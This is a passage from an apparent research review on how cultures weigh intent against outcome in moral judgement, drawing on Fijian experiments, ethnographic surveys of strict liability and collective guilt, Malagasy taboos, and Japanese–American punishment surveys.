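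The stories covered all four combinations of intent and outcome and stated explicitly what the man knew, believed or wanted. Being explicit was important on Yasawa, where a norm against guessing what others think might otherwise have led participants to fill in missing details differently. Participants rated how good or bad the act was, and how much reward or punishment the man deserved, on five-point scales from −2 to +2.

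Yasawans rated accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts, while Indo-Fijians and North Americans rated failed attempts worse than accidents, by 0.85 and 0.50 points respectively. This fits the prediction from the opacity norm and not the one from collectivism. Indo-Fijians judged failed attempts about as harshly as North Americans did, while Yasawans judged them 0.3 to 0.4 points more mildly than either group.

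Yasawans nevertheless judged deliberate harm worst of all. They rated it 0.29 points worse than an accident and 0.39 points more deserving of punishment, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The effect of intent was therefore small, but this study measured it with clearer stories and more than twice as many islanders as the ten-society study. There was also no sign of the reversal that Mercier found in the earlier ratings of reputation. Yasawans now expected other people to judge the man about as they did themselves.

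McNamara and colleagues did not calculate intent discounts, so the ones below come from applying the formula given earlier to their published differences. In the badness ratings from Yasawa, deliberate harm is 0.29 points worse than an accident, and an accident is 0.81 points worse than no violation, so d = 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.81), or 26 per cent.

| | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
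| **Badness** | | | |
| Gap between deliberate harm and accident | 0.29 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| Gap between accident and no violation | 0.81 | 1.13 | 0.78 |
| Intent discount | 26% | 55% | 46% |
| Condemnation of a failed attempt, as a share of that for deliberate harm | 55% | 80% | 89% |
| **Punishment** | | | |
| Gap between deliberate harm and accident | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.40 |
| Gap between accident and no violation | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
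| Intent discount | 43% | 62% | 55% |
| Condemnation of a failed attempt, as a share of that for deliberate harm | 41% | 67% | 108% |

Yasawans have the lowest discount on both questions, and Indo-Fijians have the highest. The difference between Yasawans and North Americans is more certain for badness than for punishment. If we allow only for sampling error in the gap between deliberate harm and accident, the discount for badness is roughly 13 to 37 per cent among Yasawans and 42 to 49 per cent among North Americans. For punishment, the ranges are 32 to 50 per cent and 50 to 59 per cent, so they meet at 50. Before any division, the gap in punishment ratings between deliberate harm and accident is almost the same in the two groups, at 0.39 and 0.40 points.

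Yasawans care more about intent than the discount for accidents alone suggests. They condemned a man who meant harm but did none more than half as much as one who succeeded. If the effects of intent and outcome simply added together, this share would equal the discount, but for judgments of badness it is much larger in all three groups. Either a bad intention or a bad result seems enough to make an act look fairly bad, with the other then adding less. For punishment, the additive model fits the two Fijian groups well but not the North Americans, who punished failed attempts at least as severely as completed harms. McNamara and colleagues call this striking because Western law does not do so.

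The North American discount for badness is also about half the 88 per cent estimated for wrongness from Cushman's data. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference, because a person asked "how good or bad" an act was may reasonably count the damage it did, even if nobody did anything wrong.

### Reasons for caution about the numbers

McNamara and colleagues warn against comparing raw ratings between societies. Yasawans rated accidents 0.66 points worse than Indo-Fijians did, but they also rated the innocent, harmless version of the story 0.98 points worse, so the first gap alone isn't evidence of a more severe attitude to accidents. Compared with the North Americans, Yasawans rated accidents 0.37 points worse and the harmless version 0.35 points worse. Comparisons within each group are more informative. The discount depends only on those, though it can't correct for a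 group that uses one part of the scale differently from the rest.

A more serious problem is that Yasawans did not fully accept that the accidents were accidents. When the researchers asked whether the man had acted on purpose or by accident, the Yasawans' average answer was near the middle of the scale. The other two groups' averages were more than one point closer to "by accident". Yasawans saw accidents as less intentional than failed attempts or deliberate harms, so they had understood the stories. But if they suspected some purpose behind the accident, they had less reason to excuse it, and the small reduction in blame they gave for accidents partly reflects what they believed about the man's intent rather than how much weight they gave to intent.

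McNamara and colleagues suggest that Yasawans might have believed this because they sometimes attribute illness and death to sorcery, and so may suspect a hidden purpose behind events that look uncontrolled. The researchers also cite ethnographic work from Mayan Mexico, where people class both honest mistakes and deliberate lies as deception.

Oddly, Indo-Fijians said on average that the accidents had affected the victim slightly *positively*. If they did not think anyone had suffered, their leniency towards accidents is partly a judgement about the outcome, and their 55 per cent discount is probably too high. Their severity towards failed attempts is better evidence that they care about intent, because it doesn't depend on how they saw the accidents.

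The main finding, that Yasawans judge accidents worse than failed attempts, is also less firm than it first appeared. The difference of 0.20 points for badness was barely statistically significant, and the difference of 0.15 for punishment narrowly missed significance. In *God's mind on morality*, McNamara, Senanayake and colleagues (2021) then separated the participants who had also been asked how God would judge the act from those who had not. Yasawans asked about God judged accidents 0.40 points worse than failed attempts, while the others judged the two almost identically (a difference of −0.001).

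The North Americans who were asked about God wanted to punish failed attempts more than completed harms, while the rest judged completed harms worst, as Western law does. Questions about God seem to have pushed each cultural group further in the direction it already leaned. However, unless participants were randomly assigned to hear these questions, those who heard them may have differed from the rest in other ways.

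The results support the weaker claim that outcomes matter more to Yasawans than to North Americans, but Yasawans do not reliably judge a bad outcome worse than a bad intention. Yasawans who were not asked a question about God judged an accident and a failed attempt equally bad, whereas North Americans judged the failed attempt worse whether or not they were asked the question.

### Asking people to think about thoughts

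If Yasawans give little weight to intent because they do not habitually think about minds, a reminder to do so should bring their judgements closer to other people's. McNamara and colleagues tested this in 2014 and 2015 with 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students.

Before hearing each story, participants listed either thoughts or actions that God would and would not want from them, and said whether God would reward or punish them for these. The Yasawans had four sessions about a day apart, two with questions about thoughts and two with questions about actions. In half of the sessions, the questions were about local ancestor spirits instead of God. This made no detectable difference, so the researchers combined the answers. The Canadians judged two stories in a single session, one after the questions about thoughts and the other after the questions about actions.

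The reminder had a large effect on how Yasawans judged failed attempts. After thinking about thoughts, they rated them 0.76 points worse than after thinking about actions, and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment. They now wanted to punish a failed attempt more than an accident, by 0.65 points. But they did not become detectably milder about accidents. The discount shows this clearly. For badness it was 18 per cent after thoughts and 19 per cent after actions. (These figures are not comparable with those from the first study, because the second used fewer kinds of story and adjusted the ratings for how intentional each participant thought the act was.)

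The Canadians' judgements did not change significantly. McNamara and colleagues suggest that the Canadians already think about minds so much that a reminder adds nothing. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is modest, though, because the test for a difference was only just significant for badness and not significant for punishment.

The experiment is good evidence that Yasawans can use intentions in moral judgement. A few minutes of questions led them to condemn a man severely for something he had only tried to do. The experiment also makes it unlikely that they had ignored intent because the interview confused them, since the extra questions made the task longer and harder.

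The result is weaker evidence that Yasawans judge accidents as they do because they pay little attention to minds. If they had been overlooking the man's innocence, a reminder to consider his thoughts should have made them judge him less harshly, but it did not. This may be because the questions were about thoughts that God would punish as well as thoughts that God would welcome. Listing sinful thoughts would remind villagers that wicked thoughts are themselves offences. They would then judge a man who tried to poison the water more harshly, but would have no new reason to forgive an accident.

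The study also had no control group that answered neither the questions about thoughts nor those about actions. The questions about thoughts may have made Yasawans harsher on failed attempts, or the questions about actions may have made them milder. A better test would include such a group and would direct attention to minds without mentioning sin or punishment, for example by asking people to describe what a friend knows about fishing.

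### How people expected God to judge

The 2021 follow-up examined whether Christianity had changed how Yasawans think about intent. There was some reason to expect that it had, because Protestants in earlier research were more likely than Jews or Catholics to say that a thought alone can be a sin, and missionaries brought confession and an emphasis on inner belief to many Pacific societies.

McNamara and colleagues first asked 108 iTaukei Fijians to list what the Christian God, the ancestor spirits and the police like and dislike. About a quarter of the items for God included either the word for "spirit" or a particle that turns an action into a trait, as in "a person who is habitually good". Only 2 per cent of the items for the ancestor spirits did, and 4 per cent for the police. These villagers seem to think the Christian God is concerned with people's character and inner life, while the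 ancestor spirits care mainly about ritual and respect for village custom.

One might therefore expect the villagers to say that God judges by intentions. To test this, the researchers used main-study participants' answers about how much God would punish the man in each story. They compared these answers with the same participants' ratings of how intentional the act was and how badly it had affected the victim. The table gives the increase in expected punishment for each additional point on either rating scale.

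| | For a more intentional act | For a worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| North Americans | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Yasawans expected God to punish by results and North Americans expected God to punish by intentions, so each group expected God to judge much as it did. The Yasawan figure for intent and the North American figure for outcome are both too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis used participants' own ratings of how intentional the act was, which avoids the problem that Yasawans saw accidents as less accidental. Even Yasawans who thought the man had acted deliberately did not expect God to punish him noticeably more.

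In the experiment with reminders, Yasawans who had thought about actions expected God to punish bad outcomes much more than good ones. When they had thought about thoughts instead, the effect of outcome was about a third as large. The effect of intent was close to zero in both cases. In the villagers' own judgements, by contrast, the reminder about thoughts had mainly increased the condemnation of bad intentions. This difference is hard to explain if the reminder simply made minds more noticeable.

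### Distrust of what people say they intended

Rumsey (2013), in *Intersubjectivity, deception and the 'opacity of other minds'*, offers a rival account of claims that other minds are unknowable, based on the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea. On this account, people who make such claims care about intentions but distrust what others say they intended.

Besides the legal disputes described earlier, Rumsey studied conversations between parents and young children. Barrett and Saxe report that Ku Waru families mention specific beliefs and desires much less often than comparable North American families, as one would expect where a norm discourages such talk. But they mention lying and deceit much more often. A parent who warns a child about liars teaches the child that what people say may differ from what they think.

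Other Ku Waru customs also suggest that people pay attention to what others have in mind. According to Mayer's summary of Rumsey's earlier work, clansmen gathered before a battle to confess their grudges and secret offences, because they believed that a man who fought with these still on his mind was more likely to die. The Ku Waru also treat the condition of a person's skin as a reliable sign of their state of mind, and they say that lovers can know each other's thoughts. They deny that minds can be known mainly in cases where someone's intentions are in dispute, as after a crime. Barrett and Saxe conclude that opacity norms may be a sign that people are especially vigilant about what others have in mind.

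Several of the Fijian results fit Rumsey's account better than they fit the idea that Yasawans seldom think about minds, although Yasawa is a different society and nobody has analysed its disputes and family conversations in the same way. Yasawans hesitated to call an accident an accident even when the narrator did so, as a distrustful listener might. Distrust would also explain why the reminder had such a lopsided effect, since thinking about thoughts may make a bad intention seem more important without making an innocent one easier to believe.

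Two results fit Rumsey's reading less well. Yasawans judged failed attempts less harshly than the other groups did, and distrust of excuses doesn't explain this, because wrongdoers don't usually pretend to have meant harm when they didn't. Yasawans also expected God to judge by the outcome. If intentions matter but people cannot verify them, a God who knows everyone's intentions should judge by them, and the Ku Waru litigants seem to have reasoned in roughly this way. Yasawans may have attributed their own habits of judgement to God, as brain-imaging research suggests Western believers do, so this second result counts only moderately against Rumsey's reading.

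Distrust is therefore more likely to explain why Yasawans make so little allowance for accidents than why they judge failed attempts relatively mildly. McNamara and colleagues have made their data public, so this explanation could be tested more directly. If the Yasawans who rated an accident as clearly accidental still condemned it almost as much as a deliberate harm, disbelief could not explain their judgment.

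## Accidental killing, compensation and taboo in the ethnographic record

People in the experiments described so far judged invented stories, but anthropologists have recorded what communities did after real accidental killings. Their accounts seldom show how much blame people privately thought the killer deserved, but they describe revenge, payments and rituals, and cover many more societies than any experiment has.

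Curtin and colleagues searched this record for strict liability before they turned to kinship. They wanted to answer critics who suspect that participants in the experiments misunderstood the questions. Misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation if ethnographers studying something else often came across communities that treated accidental killers like murderers. They found enough evidence to classify 38 societies. Strict liability was clearly present in 16 and absent in 12, and the other 10 were intermediate.

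### How the researchers coded the ethnographies

The researchers started with the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 societies that anthropologists chose to be as diverse as possible, so that groups with shared origins or borrowed customs would not count several times. The Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies, covers 146 of them. The researchers searched the archive for passages on liability and for the words "accident", "murder" and "responsibility", which gave them 4,706 paragraphs to read.

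Two coders each took half of the sample, copied out the relevant passages and rated each society. They then exchanged excerpts and rated each other's societies without seeing the original ratings. This made the ratings fairly independent, but the second coder could not notice anything the first had failed to copy out. Curtin and colleagues report in their supplement that the coders agreed on 64 per cent of 42 societies, and on 95 per cent of the 20 that both felt confident about. Most of the disagreements involved an intermediate rating. Four societies were dropped because the coders could not settle on a rating.

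The coders used the intermediate rating in two ways. They first gave it to societies where the evidence conflicted. While settling their disagreements, they also began to use it where an accidental killer faced a serious penalty but a lighter one than a murderer. For example, the dead person's relatives might have no right to kill him but could demand a very large payment, known as a blood price or wergild. The total of 10 therefore combines societies whose practice is unclear with societies that do consider intent.

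Missing data are a bigger problem, because the researchers found too little evidence to classify 108 of the 146 societies. If none of those had strict liability, the true share would be 11 per cent, and if all of them had it, 85 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the 42 per cent among the classified societies may be far from the true figure. Ethnographers may have been more likely to record rules that surprised them, and a European might not have thought a forgiven accident worth mentioning. Evidence was also more often available where kinship was more intense, so the 38 classified societies are not a random sample. Curtin and colleagues treat their results only as suggesting how widespread these rules have been.

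Three quarters of the strict-liability cases concern deaths, so the survey is mostly evidence about homicide. People who demand a life for an accidental killing may readily forgive an accidental bruise.

The table shows how the societies made their living. Its last column covers collective guilt, the practice of holding a whole family or clan responsible for what one member did. Hunter-gatherers count as "complex" if they had at least two of the following: food stores, a more settled life, larger communities and more local hierarchy.

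| Livelihood | Strict liability present | Intermediate | Absent | Collective guilt present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile hunter-gatherers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Complex hunter-gatherers | 7 | 1 | 3 | 10 of 22 |
| Horticulturalists | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 of 14 |
| Pastoralists | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 8 |
| Intensive farmers | 3 | 2 | 5 | 12 of 17 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| **Total** | **16** | **10** | **12** | **45 of 71** |

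Strict liability occurs in many parts of the world and under very different economies. The survey includes too few societies to conclude much about any one way of life. It has evidence from only two mobile hunter-gatherer societies, so we can't use it to determine whether strict liability is an ancient human practice.

### What happened to accidental killers

The Nivkh, hunter-gatherers of eastern Siberia, are the most severe case that Curtin and colleagues quote. The ethnographer Shternberg reported that they had a duty to avenge every death caused by another person, even if it was a pure accident or the person was only indirectly involved. The dead man's closest clansman had to kill the killer or another male of his clan, and even newborn children were not safe.

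The Suku of the Congo instead demanded a payment of two slaves from the killer's side, whether the death was accidental or premeditated. Kopytoff, who described the system, adds that nobody could argue for a smaller payment by pleading accident, because such matters were "legally irrelevant". Among the Gikuyu of Kenya, according to Jomo Kenyatta, the council of elders treated murder and manslaughter alike. It was chiefly concerned with the fact that one man had taken another's life, rather than with the motive or manner of the killing.

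Other societies reduced the penalty. In the Albanian town of Krujë, two men were examining a revolver that they didn't know was loaded when it went off and killed one of them. People held the survivor guilty of murder but, because of the circumstances, required only a conventional payment of twenty-five gold coins. Among the Eastern Toraja of Indonesia, two men were spending the night on a bridge used for catching eels when one mistook the other's leg for an eel and cut it. The injured man bled to death, and the other paid two buffaloes. He had meant to make the cut, so this was a mistake of fact rather than strictly an accident. The ethnographers call people who had to pay such fines "imprudent", so the fine may have been partly for carelessness.

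A Kazakh who killed without premeditation owed no blood price, only a gift of clothing and the cost of the burial and memorial services. But a man who struck an attacker in self-defence did owe the blood price if the attacker died or lost the use of part of his body, even if he hadn't meant to cause such harm. This is surprising because people almost everywhere in the ten-society experiment judged a blow in self-defence to be roughly neutral. Perhaps the Kazakhs would have judged it neutral too and still expected the man to pay.

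Some of the societies that the coders classed as having strict liability also seem to have considered intent. The Northern Paiute of the western United States demanded payment for accidental deaths as well as murders, but relatives were more likely to accept it after an accident. If they refused, the killer could lose his life. According to the passage on the Innu of Canada, they did not distinguish murder from manslaughter, but its example is a death resulting from a quarrel, where the killer may not have meant to kill but usually did mean to fight. Neither passage is good evidence that people ignored intent completely. Moving just these two societies to the intermediate group would reduce the strict-liability total from 16 to 14.

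### Collective guilt

Collective guilt was more common than strict liability. Curtin and colleagues found it in 45 of 71 societies and classed another 6 as intermediate. Among the Dukagini, an Albanian group, all the males of a killer's "house" were liable to be killed in revenge, and a house might contain forty people. If a Kazakh clan failed to pay a blood price, the victim's side could kill any of its members.

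These practices disregard the mental state of the person who suffers for the crime, who may have known nothing about it, but they don't necessarily disregard the killer's. The Kazakhs would kill a murderer's innocent clansman, yet they demanded much less when the killing was unpremeditated. The Innu, by contrast, made little distinction between kinds of killing but allowed revenge only against the killer himself. Among the societies with evidence on both practices, only 48 per cent of those with collective guilt also had strict liability. Collective guilt is therefore weak evidence of how much weight a society gives to intent when it judges the person who did the harm.

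### Compensation, punishment and condemnation

When ethnographers write that a community treated accidental and deliberate killings alike, they may mean that the victim's side received the same compensation, that the killer suffered the same punishment, or that people thought equally badly of both killers. Evidence for one of these claims is not always evidence for the others.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, asked a few villagers in Madagascar what would happen if someone broke another person's bucket, either by stumbling over it or by kicking it on purpose. The villagers said the person would have to replace the bucket in both cases. Someone who had stumbled would apologise, explain that they hadn't seen it and offer a new one. Someone who had kicked it would get into a fight with the owner, who would take the matter to the village assembly, and the assembly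 might order a payment on top of the new bucket. Acting on purpose would thus bring much more anger and punishment, though the compensation would be the same.

The total payment can hide the difference between compensation and punishment. Suppose the bucket costs 10 and the assembly orders a further payment of 10 if the act was deliberate. The total is then 20 for the deliberate act and 10 for the accident, so the overall intent discount is (20 − 10) / (20 − 0), or 0.5. But the discount is 0 for the compensation and 1 for the punishment. A coder who saw only the totals would probably class these villagers as intermediate, though they make no allowance for accidents when setting compensation and a complete allowance when punishing.

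The same may be true of the blood prices in the survey. The Suku payment of two slaves was fixed, and Kopytoff's remark about legal irrelevance concerns the amount due. He does not say in that passage that the Suku thought a man who killed through carelessness was as wicked as a murderer. Barrett and Saxe argue on these grounds that rules of restitution exist to compensate victims and are weak evidence about moral judgement.

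A recent case from Papua New Guinea shows that compensation need not imply an accusation. The National's *Tribe pays compensation over death of boy in accident* describes a tribe in the Southern Highlands giving its neighbours 97,000 kina, 102 pigs, two cows, two pythons and two cassowaries after a boy died on the road. The tribe was connected to the death because one of its members owned the bus. Local leaders commended the boy's tribe for its patience and self-control, which suggests that people saw retaliation as a real possibility. The payment seems to have been a way to keep the peace between the two groups rather than a judgment of the owner's character.

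Nivkh vengeance is harder to explain as compensation, because the bereaved clan received nothing it could use. But it doesn't show that the Nivkh condemned accidental killers as wicked either, since the avengers did not spare newborns, whom nobody could have thought wicked. They may have thought that one clan's loss required a loss in the other clan.

In some places, however, payment does imply fault. Strathern and Stewart (1998), in *The Embodiment of Responsibility*, describe compensation in Mount Hagen, highland Papua New Guinea, as a wordless equivalent of confession or the logical result of confession. People there expect that if the payment isn't made, someone may fall ill or a wound may fail to heal. An outsider who sees people give pigs as compensation therefore has to know what such payments mean locally to tell whether the givers are admitting to a wrong.

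### The Igbo and the Gikuyu

Barrett and Saxe dispute how Curtin and colleagues classed two African societies, one of them the Igbo of Nigeria. The coders rated the Igbo as intermediate, relying on the ethnographer Meek, who reported that an accidental killer might return home after twenty-eight days if he sacrificed to Ala, the earth deity. In some Igbo communities, though, the penalty was the same as for murder. Barrett and Saxe cite a later author, Elechi, who writes that "Igbos distinguish between murder and manslaughter" and that people negotiate the penalty according to the circumstances of the death and the parties' history.

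Elechi's account is compatible with the intermediate rating, which already implies that intent counts for something. It is a better objection to the idea that the Igbo applied a fixed rule. Meek offers more interesting evidence in his explanation of the severe communities, where people believed that a man who killed by what Europeans would call an accident must earlier have committed an abomination against Ala. They gave him a murderer's penalty because they doubted he was innocent, not because they thought an innocent man deserved it. Someone who shared their belief about Ala and cared a great deal about guilt could reach the same verdict.

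The coders rated the Gikuyu as having strict liability. Barrett and Saxe reply that personal qualities matter a great deal in Gikuyu morality, and they cite Kinoti's account of its five virtues of honesty, generosity, justice, courage and temperance. This is good evidence that the Gikuyu judged people by more than the results of their actions, but not that they excused accidental killers, and it doesn't contradict what Kenyatta wrote about homicide.

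Kenyatta's own description supports Barrett and Saxe better than the list of virtues does. After a killing, the dead man's family took up arms and invaded the killer's homestead, hoping to kill him or a close relative. If they killed either, the case was settled, because people considered the two lives equal. Since this procedure could leave the killer alive and his brother dead, it makes more sense as a way to even out the two families' losses than as a way to punish the guilty. Evening out losses doesn't depend on whether the first death was an accident.

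Barrett and Saxe also write that most of the societies in the survey distinguish accidents from intentional harms in their rules on compensation. The totals support this only narrowly. The 12 societies without strict liability and the 10 intermediate ones make up 22 of the 38, or 58 per cent, and some of the 10 were classed as intermediate only because the evidence conflicted. In the remaining 16, the penalty for a killing may have been the same whether or not it was intended, even if people's opinions of the killers differed.

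### Whether liability was ever absolute

Anthropologists had described liability without regard to intent long before this survey. Barrett and Saxe cite Max Gluckman and Sally Moore for the observation that in many societies an injured person or their family may demand compensation or take revenge without considering the offender's reasons. Curtin and colleagues cite Moore's chapter on strict liability, published in Gluckman's 1972 collection *The allocation of responsibility*, for the idea that judging by results helps to heal resentment because the two sides needn't argue about what the offender was thinking. If this is right, a community could adopt strict liability because its members care about intentions and would quarrel over them.

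In *The Culture of Coincidence*, Goldman (1993) asked whether the concept of an accident is a Western legal invention. He studied transcripts of disputes among the Huli of Papua New Guinea, with attention to how their language expresses intention, cause and control. The Huli, he found, use ideas of accident when they argue about misfortunes, and these ideas limit a person's liability for what happens to someone else. In Goldman's view, they closely resemble Western legal thinking.

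The Huli are only one society, and evidence about them can't show that the Nivkh or the Suku argued in the same way. But Goldman's method has an advantage over most of the passages in the survey, which usually state a general rule. An ethnographer who wrote down the rule may not have recorded how people argued their way around it. Curtin and colleagues, citing Goldman, accept that people in societies with strict-liability norms sometimes consider intentions, and that scholars have occasionally neglected this.

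Rules could also be harsher than practice. The close relatives of a Toraja who died from an accidental injury might well demand the death of the person responsible, but the ethnographers knew of no case in which anyone had granted the demand. Among the Yi of China, a man accidentally killed another man's son, and his clansmen decided that he must die. He reluctantly accepted this, twice attempted suicide and very nearly died. When the dead boy's father suddenly died, nobody else pressed for the penalty. An ethnographer who recorded only the clansmen's decision would have described a stricter system than the one that existed in practice.

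People can also have a concept of accident but seldom apply it. Strathern and Stewart (2000) write that people in the New Guinea Highlands have such a concept but tend to attribute events to human agency. Like the Igbo who saw an earlier offence behind a fatal accident, Highlanders may hold people responsible for many deaths that an outsider would call accidental, and still agree that a true accident deserves less blame.

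### Incest and ignorance in Madagascar

Astuti and Bloch describe a belief that seems to make intent irrelevant. They did long-term fieldwork in Madagascar among the Vezo on the west coast and the Merina and Zafimaniry in the central highlands. People there believe that incest brings *loza*, or calamity, in which crops fail, canoes overturn at sea, women become infertile and children die. They believe this happens whether or not the couple knew they were related. A man and woman whose common ancestor lived three or four generations ago may learn of the relationship only when misfortune strikes and people look for its cause. People then judge how serious the breach was by the amount of harm and the atonement it requires. Many innocent people suffer, and many must take part in the expensive and dangerous ritual that puts things right.

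The same villagers are willing to excuse ordinary accidents. When Astuti and Bloch asked about someone who killed a neighbour's chicken by mistake, people said the person would apologise and hand over one of their own chickens, with no punishment and no reason to involve the village assembly. Villagers also considered what people knew when judging incest itself. Astuti and Bloch told a couple of people about a brother and sister who were separated at birth, met as adults and had sex. They said the siblings were not at fault, because they didn't know, but that terrible misfortune would still come to the siblings' children and families. By contrast, people were outraged by young couples who ignored their elders' warnings and threatened suicide if anyone tried to separate them.

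Astuti and Bloch conclude that people think about two things when they consider incest. One is who is to blame, where intention matters. The other is what would become of a society that permitted incest. Kinship gives these villagers their sense of a lasting order, and incest calls that whole order into question. Astuti and Bloch argue that what one couple knew hardly matters compared with such a threat.

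Sousa and Swiney (2016), in *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, reply that most of this evidence isn't about moral judgement. They argue that the belief that unknowing incest brings disaster is a belief about causes. If a man shoots at a bottle and kills a passer-by, everyone can agree that his shot caused the death, whatever he was aiming at. The suffering of innocent people needn't be a punishment either. The Malagasy verb for committing incest literally means "to cause a calamity", which suggests that people see the disaster as a natural result of the act. If so, the shared ritual may be like the help people give one another after a hurricane.

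This criticism is convincing about the disasters. Astuti and Bloch sometimes call them punishment, but they don't report that the villagers do. Sousa and Swiney point out that even if villagers think of the ritual as a duty to make amends, a couple who knew they were related might have to contribute more than a couple who didn't, and Astuti and Bloch provide no information about this. Both sides agree that the separated siblings are not to blame.

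Sousa and Swiney also doubt the explanation. If incest is frightening because it threatens the social order, deliberate incest should be much more frightening than an honest mistake, because only a couple who commit it knowingly show a willingness to defy the rules. Not all Malagasy peoples think of incest this way, either. The Bara in the south believe the harm affects only the couple and their offspring. The Karembola, also in the south, believe incest can ruin harvests and kill people, but can also bring blessings and fertility if they handle its power properly through sacrifice.

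Astuti and Bloch found more disagreement about the taboos that people inherit from their ancestors, such as a ban on eating pork. Some of these seem to work regardless of anyone's intentions. If a man breaks certain taboos while hunting sea turtles, his canoe will never catch a turtle again, even if it belongs to someone else. Yet young children can break ancestral taboos without suffering, because they are too young to understand what a taboo is. Astuti also told 15 adults about a baby found in the forest and brought up by strangers who know nothing about his parents. Twelve said the parents' food taboo would not affect him, because he would not know about it. They saw the offence as disrespect towards one's ancestors, and thought nobody could show disrespect by breaking a rule he had never heard of. The other three thought he would fall ill or go mad after eating the forbidden food, and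 that a diviner would then discover the reason.

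## Japan, the United States and other industrial societies

Most of the communities in the ethnographic record were small, and people often settled harms among relatives and neighbours. Japan and the United States, by contrast, are both rich, urban and literate, with modern criminal courts. If Japanese and Americans weigh intent differently, these shared features cannot explain the difference.

### Surveys in Detroit, Yokohama and Kanazawa

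V. Lee Hamilton, Joseph Sanders and several Japanese researchers interviewed random samples of 678 people in Detroit in 1977, 600 in Yokohama in 1978 and 640 in Kanazawa in 1979. Hamilton and Sanders analysed the answers about responsibility in *Universals in Judging Wrongdoing* (1983) and the book *Everyday Justice* (1992). According to *Two Faces of Justice* (1994), a review essay on the book, they chose Yokohama because it resembles Detroit, and Kanazawa because they thought it might represent an older, more traditional Japan.

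Hamilton, Sanders and colleagues (1988), in *Punishment and the Individual in the United States and Japan*, report what percentage of people thought something should happen to the wrongdoer in each story. (For the robber, the question was about prison.)

| Story | Detroit | Kanazawa | Yokohama |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy hurts his twin brother in a fight over baseball | 85 | 70 | 63 |
| A mother harms her four-year-old, who won't stop crying | 26 | 56 | 51 |
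| A salesman sells a defective used car | 84 | 85 | 86 |
| A foreman keeps up the pace of work and a worker gets hurt | 69 | 89 | 91 |
| A driver hits a child who darts out between parked cars | 52 | – | 92 |
| A driver hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing | 76 | – | 100 |
| A robber shoots a shop owner | 96 | – | 99 |

Each story had several versions, and the percentages are averages over all of them. For example, the robber shoots on purpose or by accident, the owner dies or survives, and the robber may or may not have a criminal record. In the family and work stories, the researchers also varied whether someone else had influenced the wrongdoer.

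### Responsibility that comes with a role

Hamilton and Sanders argue that people everywhere judge responsibility by a person's deed and their role. The deed includes what the person intended and how much harm resulted, while the role determines what others can expect of them. A foreman who never wanted a worker to get hurt may still be responsible, because he failed in his duty to keep workers safe.

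Most of the Detroit results on responsibility held in both Japanese cities, but Japanese respondents gave more weight than Americans to a person's role and the social context, and less to the deed. The answers about punishment fit this pattern, with people in Kanazawa more willing than Detroiters to act against the mother and the foreman, who have authority over the person they harm, but less willing to act against the twin.

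When people chose punishments for the family and work stories, Detroiters were in some cases more sensitive than Kanazawa residents to the wrongdoer's state of mind or to the seriousness of the harm. Kanazawa residents paid more attention to whether someone else had influenced the wrongdoer. The intent discount only compares intent with outcome, so it can't capture differences like these. Two cities could have the same discount even if intent and outcome both mattered twice as much in one of them.

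A role can also make people answerable for harms they neither intended nor directly caused. Columbia Business School's *Blame Game* describes Yasumoto Takagi, the president of a Japanese airline, who apologised on television and resigned after a crash that killed 520 people. He then travelled around the country to apologise to the victims' families. In the surveys, 34 per cent of Yokohama residents thought that the driver who hit the woman should offer to resign from his job at a university, compared with 4 per cent in Detroit. In Yokohama, people over fifty were more likely to think so. The driver's rank made no difference, although the researchers had expected people to ask more of a professor than of a clerk.

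The large gap over the driver who hits the child may have more to do with making amends than with blame. In Kanazawa, between 45 and 73 per cent of the punishments people suggested for the family and work stories were restitution, usually an apology or repayment. The coders recorded none in Detroit. Yokohama residents who wanted something to happen to the driver may also have been thinking of an apology.

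The form of the question also affected the answers. In the salesman story, Detroiters chose from a list of punishments based on American answers, while Kanazawa residents answered in their own words. When the researchers offered a list in Yokohama, 36 per cent chose demotion and 13 per cent dismissal, compared with 1 and 2 per cent in Kanazawa. But the other three family and work stories used open questions in both countries, and restitution was still absent from the Detroit answers.

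Sanders and Hamilton later asked people in Moscow about punishment. They report in *Legal Cultures and Punishment Repertoires in Japan, Russia, and the United States* that Muscovites' preferences were closer to those of people in Detroit than to those of people in Japan, so the contrast isn't simply between Americans and everyone else.

### An accidental shooting

The robbery story allows the most direct comparison of intent and outcome. The table gives the average prison sentence people chose, in approximate years. The researchers counted a life sentence as 55 and the death penalty as 56.

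| | Detroit | Yokohama |
|---|---|---|
| The robber shoots by accident | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| The robber shoots on purpose | 26.1 | 30.9 |
| The owner survives | 17.9 | 15.9 |
| The owner dies | 28.8 | 35.8 |

Sentences were 24 per cent shorter in Detroit and 28 per cent shorter in Yokohama when a robber shot someone accidentally rather than intentionally, and the effect of intent did not differ significantly between the cities. These figures understate how much lack of intent reduced punishment for the shooting itself, because the robber deserves some punishment for the robbery even if nobody gets shot.

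The owner's death added 10.9 years to the sentence in Detroit and 19.9 in Yokohama. People in Yokohama thus considered intent about as much as Detroiters did, but gave more weight to the outcome.

In the four studies reported in *The Ripple Effect*, people from East Asian backgrounds were more aware than Westerners of the indirect, distant consequences of events, including a car accident. They may therefore have more consequences in mind when they assign blame. Someone who considers how a shopkeeper's death affects the shopkeeper's family and employees is judging a larger harm than the death alone.

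A longer sentence may not mean stronger condemnation either. Yokohama residents rated reforming the criminal as a better reason for imprisonment than Detroiters did (1.54 versus 2.62, on a scale from 1 for a very good reason to 5 for a very bad one). Detroiters were more likely to approve of prison as a way to make criminals suffer.

### Wicked thoughts and accidental deaths

Religious traditions may also affect how much intent matters. Laurin (2015), in *People Calculate Rewards and Punishments in Different Ways*, distinguishes orthodox religions, which emphasise correct belief, from orthopraxic ones, which emphasise correct behaviour. Protestantism is Laurin's main example of an orthodox religion, and Judaism and Hinduism are examples of orthopraxic ones.

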